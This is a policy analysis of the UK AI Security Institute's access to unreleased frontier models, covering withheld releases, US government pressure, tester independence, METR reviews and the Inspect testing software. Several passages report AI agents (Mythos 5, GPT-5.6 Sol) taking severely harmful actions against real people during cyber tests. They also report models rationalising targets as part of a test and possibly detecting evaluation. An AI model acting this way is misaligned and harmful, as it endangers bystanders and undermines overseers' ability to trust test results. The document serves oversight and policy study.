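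No minister seems to have rebuked Google publicly. In December 2025 the government signed the memorandum in which the company promised "priority technical access", and by then Google had given the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The letter may have embarrassed Google into doing better, or the company may have returned to its normal practice, since it had been one of the most cooperative developers in 2024. Google faced five months of occasional criticism over the dispute, and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained on sale throughout.

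### Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not submitted it to the institute before release, though comparable American organisations had been able to test it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) both described this as a first for Anthropic. TNW called it the first time any major model had been kept from the institute before launch, which can't be right given what Google admitted about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

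The institute lost its head start, and it would have learned very little about Mythos 5.1's hacking ability from an ordinary customer account. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, but in most of Anthropic's products an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that the filters flag. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials.

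The institute also could not check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Ticong reported that, in the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. The closest it has come is its launch announcement, quoted by Jones, which said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access. This is about who could use the model, and a company can let a government test a model without releasing it in that country. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had done this with Mythos 5.

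The institute's own incident may have played a part. In August it reported that agents running on Mythos 5 had acted against real people during its tests. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations. A developer might hesitate to give its next model to a tester whose security had just failed. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved in those tests, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the same week.

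Pressure from Washington may also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that American developers were becoming more protectionist to keep in step with the Trump administration, and that only Washington would review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. In the example, the developer's net benefit from cooperating is 3 when a law is possible, so it would refuse if the harm from annoying its own government exceeded 3. This seems the most likely explanation, but no one has published direct evidence that the American government asked Anthropic to withhold the model. The White House did make such a request on 24 September, and by the next day Anthropic had reportedly declined to submit a second model (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

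The Cabinet Office responded without criticising Anthropic. It said that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Ministers had declined to give a running commentary in January, but were apparently willing to give one when the news was good. In the Commons on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it could also help to keep people safe and mentioned that he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell.

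Ayres and Braithwaite would have advised the government to escalate to a tougher measure. It had none available, though it could have complained publicly. Its restraint was defensible, because the institute still needed Anthropic's help and punishing the company would have achieved little if Washington was behind the refusal. The institute and Anthropic kept working together, and on 23 October they published parallel studies of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in the July tests, including Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

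The government also did little to make the threat of law more credible. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, according to Byrne's comments in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), senior officials admitted to the committee that the government had not decided how or when to act. By then, more than two years had passed since Labour first promised binding rules, and developers had little reason to expect them soon.

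Anthropic drew some criticism for its refusal. Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", TNW reported. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, in a listing that AJ Bell said could be worth $2tn. There is no sign that the refusal deterred investors, though they may care about safety testing.

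Refusing access may have political consequences later. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. If refusals persuade Parliament to fill that gap, developers will have brought about the law that cooperation was supposed to prevent. According to the theory, this is how the threat of legislation becomes credible again after companies have stopped taking it seriously, although it could take years.

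Anthropic has since turned down the MPs too. In November 2026 Byrne asked about redactions in a report by METR, the American non-profit, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full version because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, and said in the same letter that Anthropic greatly valued its partnership with the British government. The refusal is consistent with that partnership, because Anthropic's cooperation has always been voluntary and the company has decided what to share.

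### Developers that may never have taken part

Nobody outside government can draw up a reliable list of developers that have never given the institute an unreleased model, because ministers won't say. Ministers usually name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as partners. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral all took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing, but there is little public evidence of what they did afterwards. MPs did question Meta and the three usual partners in October 2026 about how they work with the institute.

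The best-known partners may be the developers that need outside testing least, because a voluntary scheme will tend to attract companies that already take safety seriously and to miss careless ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices by an American non-profit, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It doesn't show that these companies avoid the British institute, and it can't show that developers that avoid testers are less safe, because its grades give companies credit for working with outside testers.

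The usual motives for cooperating are weak for a Chinese developer. It has little reason to show an unreleased model to a close ally of the United States, and a British law would barely affect its business. The institute doesn't need the developer's permission if the developer publishes the model's parameters, as DeepSeek does. In February 2025 a minister promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The institute can keep that promise for open-weight models, but only after release. If an unwilling developer keeps its model closed, the institute can test only what customers get.

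## How far access depends on the United States government

A developer may be willing to show the institute a new model but withhold it because its own government objects. Access to most frontier models therefore depends on decisions by both the company and the American government. Outsiders often can't tell which of them was behind a refusal, and they still can't for Mythos 5.1.

The institute may persuade a developer to grant access by testing quickly and producing useful findings, but American officials can still legally block that access. Export controls let the United States government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad or to foreign nationals.

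### American control over new models in the summer of 2026

In May 2026 the Trump administration announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

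In June Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out making this a licensing regime. Late that month OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

By then the administration was already restricting particular models. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that the administration placed an export control order on Anthropic, which withdrew Mythos and Fable in response. About two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an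 American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak also gave chosen organisations early use of the companies' most advanced models. In July CNBC reported that the government now decided who could join, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An American official replied that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Even if that was formally true, the companies were unlikely to treat the next request as optional, because both had just seen an export control order take Anthropic's best models off the market.

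In early August the Trump administration met technology companies to settle a security review for new models. The review would apply only to closed models, and it was unclear how officials would enforce it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

American limits on customers did not shut the institute out at first. In July it was running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests where agents went beyond their task.

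### The September request

Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September. Kelly reported that on the same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* revealed that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber security policy, had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. *Politico*'s sources were a senior administration official and one other person, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

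The senior official gave *Politico* two reasons. The first was security, because the White House wanted to be sure that American systems were safe before partners received the models. The second was that "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

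The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at hacking endangers American networks until someone fixes the weaknesses it can find, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. The institute had admitted weeks earlier that its test environment had failed. But a developer about to sell a model worldwide will soon give foreign customers access anyway, so the argument is strongest for versions without safeguards and for models with restricted release.

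The claim of a consistent policy is harder to assess. AISI reported that it had tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 earlier in 2026 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model at the start of September. These tests fit the policy only if American testers had finished testing each model first.

Having to wait for American testers can have the same effect on the institute as a ban, even though the request, on its face, set only the order of testing. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch, the interval in Trump's executive order. If the American testers take 20 days, the institute has ten left, which is enough for automated tests and some attacks on the safeguards but not for a study with human participants. If they take all 30, the institute has no time to test the model before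 release.

*Kommersant*, citing *Politico*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not object. Anthropic reportedly complied, but it is less clear what OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, because the company declined to comment. Both companies had worked closely with the institute for more than a year, but neither publicly defended the institute's access when the US government objected.

### The reversal in October

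On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped the request. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue.

The length of the restriction is uncertain because the White House has not published the date of its request. *Politico*'s story and the newspaper report of the reversal were 17 days apart. If the request was meant to cover the models launched on 22 September, it must have been made before that date. If it also explains why the institute never received Mythos 5.1, the restriction lasted at least 40 days, from 1 September to 11 October.

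Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). He had good reason for caution, because the White House had made and withdrawn its request within weeks, and no published agreement prevents it from making another.

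### Why the White House changed its mind

*The Telegraph* gave the only specific explanation for the reversal, that Narayan lobbied for it behind the scenes, and other outlets repeated it. Narayan told Bloomberg that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The lobbying probably helped, but the story also makes the minister look good. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

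Nobody has reported what Britain offered in return, if anything. Britain doesn't seem to have softened its public position on regulation. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that Narayan was preparing to argue, the day after the news broke, that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Burnham had pledged at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves. Britain may still have made a private concession, such as promising to share results with American officials first or to tighten security at the institute.

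The White House may also have changed its mind for its own reasons. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which The Straits Times took as a sign that the president's opposition to binding safety requirements was weakening. Or American testers may have finished reviewing the September models, which would have removed the reason for making the British wait. The evidence for lobbying is the most direct, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

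### Whether access held in November

The first large releases after the reversal suggest that it did. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card, whose section 6.5.7 covered the institute's testing. The institute could hardly have completed that work in two days, so Anthropic almost certainly gave it the model before launch. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range about a week before release.

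Anthropic also seems to have widened access to the less restricted model. It had offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cyber security or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programmes. It is unclear how many foreign applicants Anthropic has accepted, or whether American officials still influence who gets access.

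Two developers cooperated within six weeks of the reversal, which is encouraging but only a weak test of the arrangement. According to Kommersant, the reversal also covered Google, but there is less evidence of what happened to its models afterwards. Google DeepMind's London base may not protect the institute's access, because the party to DeepMind's memorandum is its American parent company.

### What Britain has to bargain with

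Britain's best asset is the institute's expertise. The institute reports funding of £66m a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5bn. Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Americans also benefit as much as anyone from the safeguards it has helped developers improve.

But Britain can't easily use this expertise as a threat. If it refused to help American companies, it would give up the access it was trying to protect. Its position would also weaken as a dispute went on, because the testers' knowledge of the newest models would go out of date and some testers might leave for jobs where they could still work on those models, possibly with the American government.

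A second testing team is useful because two teams rarely find all the same flaws. In an invented example, if American and British testers, working independently, each found 60% of a model's serious flaws, together they would find 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), which is 24 percentage points more than the Americans would find alone. If the Americans improved to 90%, the two teams would find 96%, and the British would add only six points. The benefit would be smaller still if both teams used similar methods.

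The American agreements of May 2026 could therefore make British help less valuable over time. For now, the institute's second opinion probably still matters, if Brundage is right to rate it above CAISI. The two bodies assessed Kimi K3 together in July, which also suggests that American testers found their British colleagues useful even as the White House tightened its control over American models.

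Britain's third asset is its intelligence relationship with the United States. The two countries have shared intercepted communications under a formal agreement since 1946 and already trust each other with extremely sensitive secrets. This makes it easier to argue that British testers can safely handle an unreleased model. The institute has some staff from the national security community and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

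However, the relationship is a weak bargaining tool. Britain relies heavily on American intelligence and would be reckless to risk losing it for early access to AI models. The relationship also did not prevent the September request, in which the White House treated Britain as a partner that could wait. It may have helped British officials to be heard afterwards, but there is no public evidence that they used it.

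All three assets give American officials reasons to want British testers involved, but none would make a refusal very damaging to the United States. Britain is therefore well placed to persuade an administration that cares about testing, but it would have little leverage if the administration decided that foreign testing was a nuisance.

### The warning from MPs in July

On 7 July, eleven weeks before *Politico*'s story, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that British scientists could lose access "at a whim" to important technologies in AI, space and quantum computing. The committee pointed to the recent American restrictions and blamed Britain's lack of its own capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). It urged ministers to explain how the country would become less dependent on foreign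 companies and governments, and called for an "over-arching plan".

The committee was worried about scientists who use AI in their research, but scientists who test AI face much the same danger. The White House gave reasons in September, so "whim" may be unfair, but Britain had no right to be consulted and no way to appeal.

A successful British developer would help the researchers more than the institute's testers. Researchers could switch to a British model if they lost access to an American one. The institute would gain a frontier model within British jurisdiction, but it would still need to know what the American models can do, because British companies, public bodies and criminals would keep using them. The institute's most reliable fallback is still open-weight models, which the American review announced in August does not cover.

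## Whether a tester that needs access can be independent

The institute needs developers, and the American government, to keep letting it test new models, so it has a reason not to annoy them. An independent tester would report the same findings whoever they embarrassed. For the institute, that requires independence in three senses:

- from developers, so that no company can soften its findings with money, shares, a job offer or the threat of withholding a model;
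- from ministers, so that they can't steer it away from subjects or conclusions that would embarrass the government;
- in publishing, so that neither a developer nor a minister can stop or rewrite a report.

A tester can be independent in one of these ways but not in the others. For example, a university laboratory may have no obligations to ministers but have signed away its right to publish.

Developers tend to discuss only independence from themselves. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. British taxpayers fund the institute, so it meets the financial condition. It arguably fails the operational one, because it can't test an unreleased Claude model unless Anthropic supplies it. But on that strict reading, every outside tester without a legal right of access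 would fail, so Anthropic presumably meant something looser.

### The argument that dependence makes a tester cautious

The argument against the institute's independence is that it needs the next model, which the developer can refuse to supply. On this argument, the institute avoids giving offence because it knows a developer is more likely to refuse a tester that has embarrassed it.

The institute depends on developers for access to new models and could not have obtained its most alarming results without their help. Developers can refuse that access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It is less clear that they punish criticism. On 4 August 2026 the institute reported how badly Mythos 5 had behaved in its July tests, and four weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Pressure from Washington is a likelier explanation than retaliation, despite the timing.

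Later events don't fit the argument. In late September the institute published its unflattering simulations of GPT-6 Astra, and by 10 November it was testing Astra's successor before release. On 23 October it published a harsh study of Mythos 5. Anthropic released its next models 17 days later, after the institute had tested them. Those tests may have begun before the study came out, but Anthropic knew the study was coming, because it published its own analysis the same day.

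The American non-profit METR had a similar experience. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automated AI research. METR also reviewed the revisions Anthropic planned to make to its report, and five months later the company gave METR far more access.

It is harder to test whether the institute softens its findings in advance, because outsiders can't see what it decided not to publish and can only look for a pattern in its published findings.

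### Named and anonymous results

The study of 23 October is the best evidence that the institute can be blunt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

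These findings weaken the explanation most convenient for Anthropic, that the model treated the situation as a game. Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The institute and Anthropic also disagreed publicly about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being tested. The dispute suggests some independence, because a tester anxious to please Anthropic would probably have avoided the question.

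But the institute could hardly have left Mythos 5 out of the study, because the agents had approached strangers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the institute had worked with GitHub to notify them. The study's abstract mentions similar results from other companies' models without naming them. The September report on Astra is a better test of independence, since nothing had escaped into the real world and the institute chose to investigate. But OpenAI had already published unflattering results from the institute in Astra's system card, so the institute risked less by publishing its own report.

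AISI's publications from late 2025 look more cautious. *Investigating models for misalignment*, part of an "ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic, named three Claude models and reported that none had sabotaged safety research in AISI's simulations, though two often refused to help with it. A month later, the Trends Report described models whose safeguards had failed against basic, widely available attacks, but named none of them. AISI therefore named models when reporting good results but not when reporting the worst ones, which is what we would expect if the argument from dependence were right. Two publications are too few to show a pattern, however, and AISI has since named models in much less flattering reports.

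There is also an innocent reason for anonymity, since naming a poorly defended model would help criminals choose a target. That reason no longer applies once the developer has fixed the weakness or retired the model, and the institute could then publish the name. For now, a hospital or bank choosing between models can't use the Trends Report to avoid the weakest.

The institute's criticism covers how models behave and how long their safeguards last, but it seems never to have publicly criticised a developer's decision to release a model. It did not do so even when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before the testers could check the repaired safeguards.

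### Whether developers see reports first

Developers see at least some findings first. In 2024 the British and American institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI initial results before the models were released, and published their joint reports within four weeks of release. The paired studies of October 2026 also required some coordination.

Showing a developer the findings early is good practice when they include a security flaw, because the developer needs time to fix it. Letting the developer comment can also catch mistakes. A tester loses its freedom to publish only if the developer can block a report or remove parts of it. The institute's access agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has that right.

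METR deals with this problem by attaching a statement on redactions to its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The institute could easily add a similar sentence to its own reports. When it left its biology findings out of the 2024 report on Claude, readers learned that something was missing but not who had decided to omit it.

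### How METR came to criticise Anthropic

METR has no legal powers either, but it has judged Anthropic's conduct more directly than the institute has. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

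Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

By then Anthropic had agreed to more generous terms for future work. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any such removal.

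The company used that right heavily. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators gave their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic had no veto this time, whereas it had one during the earlier review and removed nothing. The difference is probably that the earlier reviewers had read only one internal report, while the later team had seen extensive private data and so had more to report that Anthropic wanted to withhold.

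Cotra (2026) warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, against relying on evaluators' private judgement. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need the evidence to check the evaluators' reasoning and to develop standards. The same objection applies to findings that the institute shares only with ministers and developers.

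Still, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

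Several circumstances probably made this criticism possible. Anthropic had publicly promised stronger outside assessment in September, and suppressing a review would have hurt its reputation when it was about to sell shares. METR discloses redactions, which made quiet censorship difficult. METR was also assessing an argument Anthropic had given it, and could point out gaps without revealing many secrets. The institute, by contrast, mostly tests models, and a detailed account of how it broke one could help an attacker.

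METR is not a perfect model of independence, however. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, SE Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants them. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The October review shows that METR can be blunt despite these ties, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

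If METR can criticise a developer despite having no legal right of access, the lack of that right can't fully explain the institute's caution. The institute's position in government may matter as much.

### Joint research and staff moves

The institute also works with the companies it tests. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and it built its 2025 simulations for Claude on Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, which it adapted so that models suspected less often that they were being tested. Such work saves time, but a team that hopes to write future papers with a developer has more to lose from a dispute with it. Sharing tools could also cause the institute to miss the same problems as the developer, if a model passes the institute's test because the developer trained it against something similar.

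The AI Security Institute's staff also have connections to developers and the government. The institute advertises its "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who know how developers build models and where the weaknesses are likely to be. They may also have friends at their old companies, or shares in them. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became Starmer's adviser on AI, which connected the institute more closely to Downing Street.

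Moves from the institute to developers are harder to trace, and there seems to be no public count of them. The hope of earning an AI company's salary might influence even testers who never move. Research on other industries is mixed. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill. Breaking a developer's safeguards also demonstrates a skill that developers pay for, so testers may have a strong incentive to find flaws even if they have little incentive to publicise them.

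Politicians and their advisers have moved to AI companies more visibly. Sunak, who founded the institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, after leaving office. In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called Clifford's plan to keep both posts "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked Narayan how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information. Her complaint was about ARIA, which is separate from the institute, and is not evidence that anyone testing models has such a conflict.

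### Ministers who want the companies' money

Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and the memoranda they signed with developers are mostly about growth. Onwurah addressed her letter to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office, which houses the institute, and the business department. Narayan may therefore have to welcome a company's new data centre and also respond to a damning test of its model.

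This could make the government reluctant to criticise. In September 2025, less than three weeks after 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, the company announced £5bn of investment in Britain. Ministers celebrated the investment and seem not to have publicly criticised Google over the accusation. They may have thought the accusation weak, and there is no public evidence that they asked the institute to withhold a finding. In August 2026 the institute published a detailed account of its own security failure, which was awkward for the government as well.

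The institute's scientists have little formal protection if ministers interfere. Britain's official statisticians answer to a board that Parliament made independent of ministers in 2007, so a chancellor can't delay bad inflation figures. The institute is part of a ministry, and ministers excluded bias and freedom of speech from its remit in 2025. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper convened by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, warned that the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had become less effective because the government never made it independent as planned.

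### Close relations or a legal right

The institute can reply that working closely with developers helps it find flaws. It said it could switch off developers' cyber filters because it was a "trusted testing partner", and if the filters had stayed on, it would probably not have discovered what Mythos 5 would do. Anthropic's list of known vulnerabilities and OpenAI's weekly meetings with the testers also depended on trust. The think tank's paper used this argument against turning the institute into a regulator, although the think tank had consulted industry, which has an interest in avoiding one.

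Good relations with a developer help a tester find flaws, but they don't determine whether the tester can tell the public. A developer could cooperate fully under an agreement that gave it time to fix flaws before publication but no veto. The developer might then share less for fear that the tester would publish it, but Anthropic accepted roughly these terms with METR.

Others think a statutory right of access would let the institute be blunter, because no developer could punish it by withholding the next model. Ilott and Leung seemed to agree in 2024, when they linked a statutory footing to the independence the institute needed. Such a right would remove the main concern about depending on developers, but it would not make engineers volunteer what they know or stop a minister from shelving a report.

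Legal powers do not prevent testers from becoming too friendly with a company either. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, examined how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Its supervisors had the legal authority that METR and the institute lack, but Beim found they had still been too deferential to the bankers.

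## Grants, free software and research funding in place of legal power

The institute can't order a developer to do anything, but it can make useful work cheaper for people willing to do it. It gives away its model-testing software, pays outside scientists for research, helps some of them get computing power, and trains staff who later take its methods elsewhere. In Hood's classification, these non-coercive means of influence draw on money and organisation instead of authority.

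Grants and free software work mainly by lowering costs. A small non-profit that wants to test models must first write or buy the software, and an economist with an idea about controlling AI needs a salary while working on it. If the state covers those costs, more people do the work, and they tend to do it the way the state does. But some would have done it anyway, so a long list of users or grant-holders doesn't show how much difference the state has made.

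### How Inspect tests a model

The institute writes and runs many of its tests in Inspect, software that anyone has been able to download and change for free since May 2024. J.J. Allaire, who had worked on the popular statistics program RStudio, led its development. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) wrote that its main purpose was to provide technical infrastructure for collaboration on safety testing, particularly in the public sector.

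In the manual, AISI's *Inspect*, a test is a "task" with three parts:

- a dataset, which is a list of questions, each with a target (the right answer, or guidance for marking);
- a solver, the procedure that gets an answer from the model, which can be a single request or an agent using tools over many steps;
- a scorer, which compares the answer with the target.

One of the manual's examples tests a model's advice on computer security. The question is how to store passwords in a database, and the target answer is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". Hashing scrambles a password so that a thief can't easily recover it, and salt is random text added to the password beforehand. The solver sends the model an instruction that it is a security expert and should answer in a few words, followed by the question.

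Suppose the model answers "Argon2, with a different salt for each user". A program that looked for identical wording would mark this wrong, so the scorer uses a language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target. It should accept this answer but reject "encrypt them with a secret key", because anyone who stole the key could read every password. Inspect repeats the process for each question and calculates the share of correct answers. If the model gets 40 out of 50 right, it scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Another model that got 43 right might be no better.

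The user can test a different developer's model by changing the model's name in the command. Inspect connects to more than 20 providers and can run open-weight models on the user's own machines. For a hacking test, the user replaces the simple solver with an agent, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains the hidden flag.

### Who has adopted it

According to AISI, Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. Apollo cited features that would have taken it months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on top of Inspect, and contributes code to Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the core software.

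Other governments' institutes, including CAISI, also use the software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that CAISI would receive only about $10m that year, so CAISI has good reason to reuse software that Britain has already paid for.

AI developers also use the institute's Inspect software. Anthropic built Petri, its free tool for alignment tests, on Inspect, The Decoder reported. In Petri, one AI model puts the model being tested through simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The institute has therefore shaped part of a leading developer's internal testing without asking it for anything. Anthropic would almost certainly have run such tests without Inspect, though the software probably saved its engineers some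 time.

Anthropic later handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Allaire that now develops Inspect with the institute. Anthropic hoped people would trust Petri's results more if no AI company controlled the tool.

### Whether shared software makes results comparable

Hogarth argued in the AI Security Institute's progress report of May 2024 that open-source software could help coordinate work across borders and institutions. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* goes further, predicting that Inspect will allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which introduced an extension for hacking tests, made the more modest argument that teams often rewrite the same set-up code for every new test, which slows research and makes reliability harder to ensure.

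There is good evidence that Inspect saves time, since Apollo switched to it despite having working software of its own. The evidence that it makes results consistent is weaker. Two laboratories can both use Inspect and report very different scores for the same model, because each chooses its own solver, scorer and limits. For example, one of the manual's hacking examples gives the agent three attempts at each flag. If a model has a 40% chance of finding a flag on each independent attempt, it will on average find 40% of the flags with one attempt each and 78% with three (1 − 0.6³).

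The marking can vary too. In the password example, the model under test marks its own answers unless the user chooses another model. A model that marks leniently could then outscore a stricter one with equally good answers.

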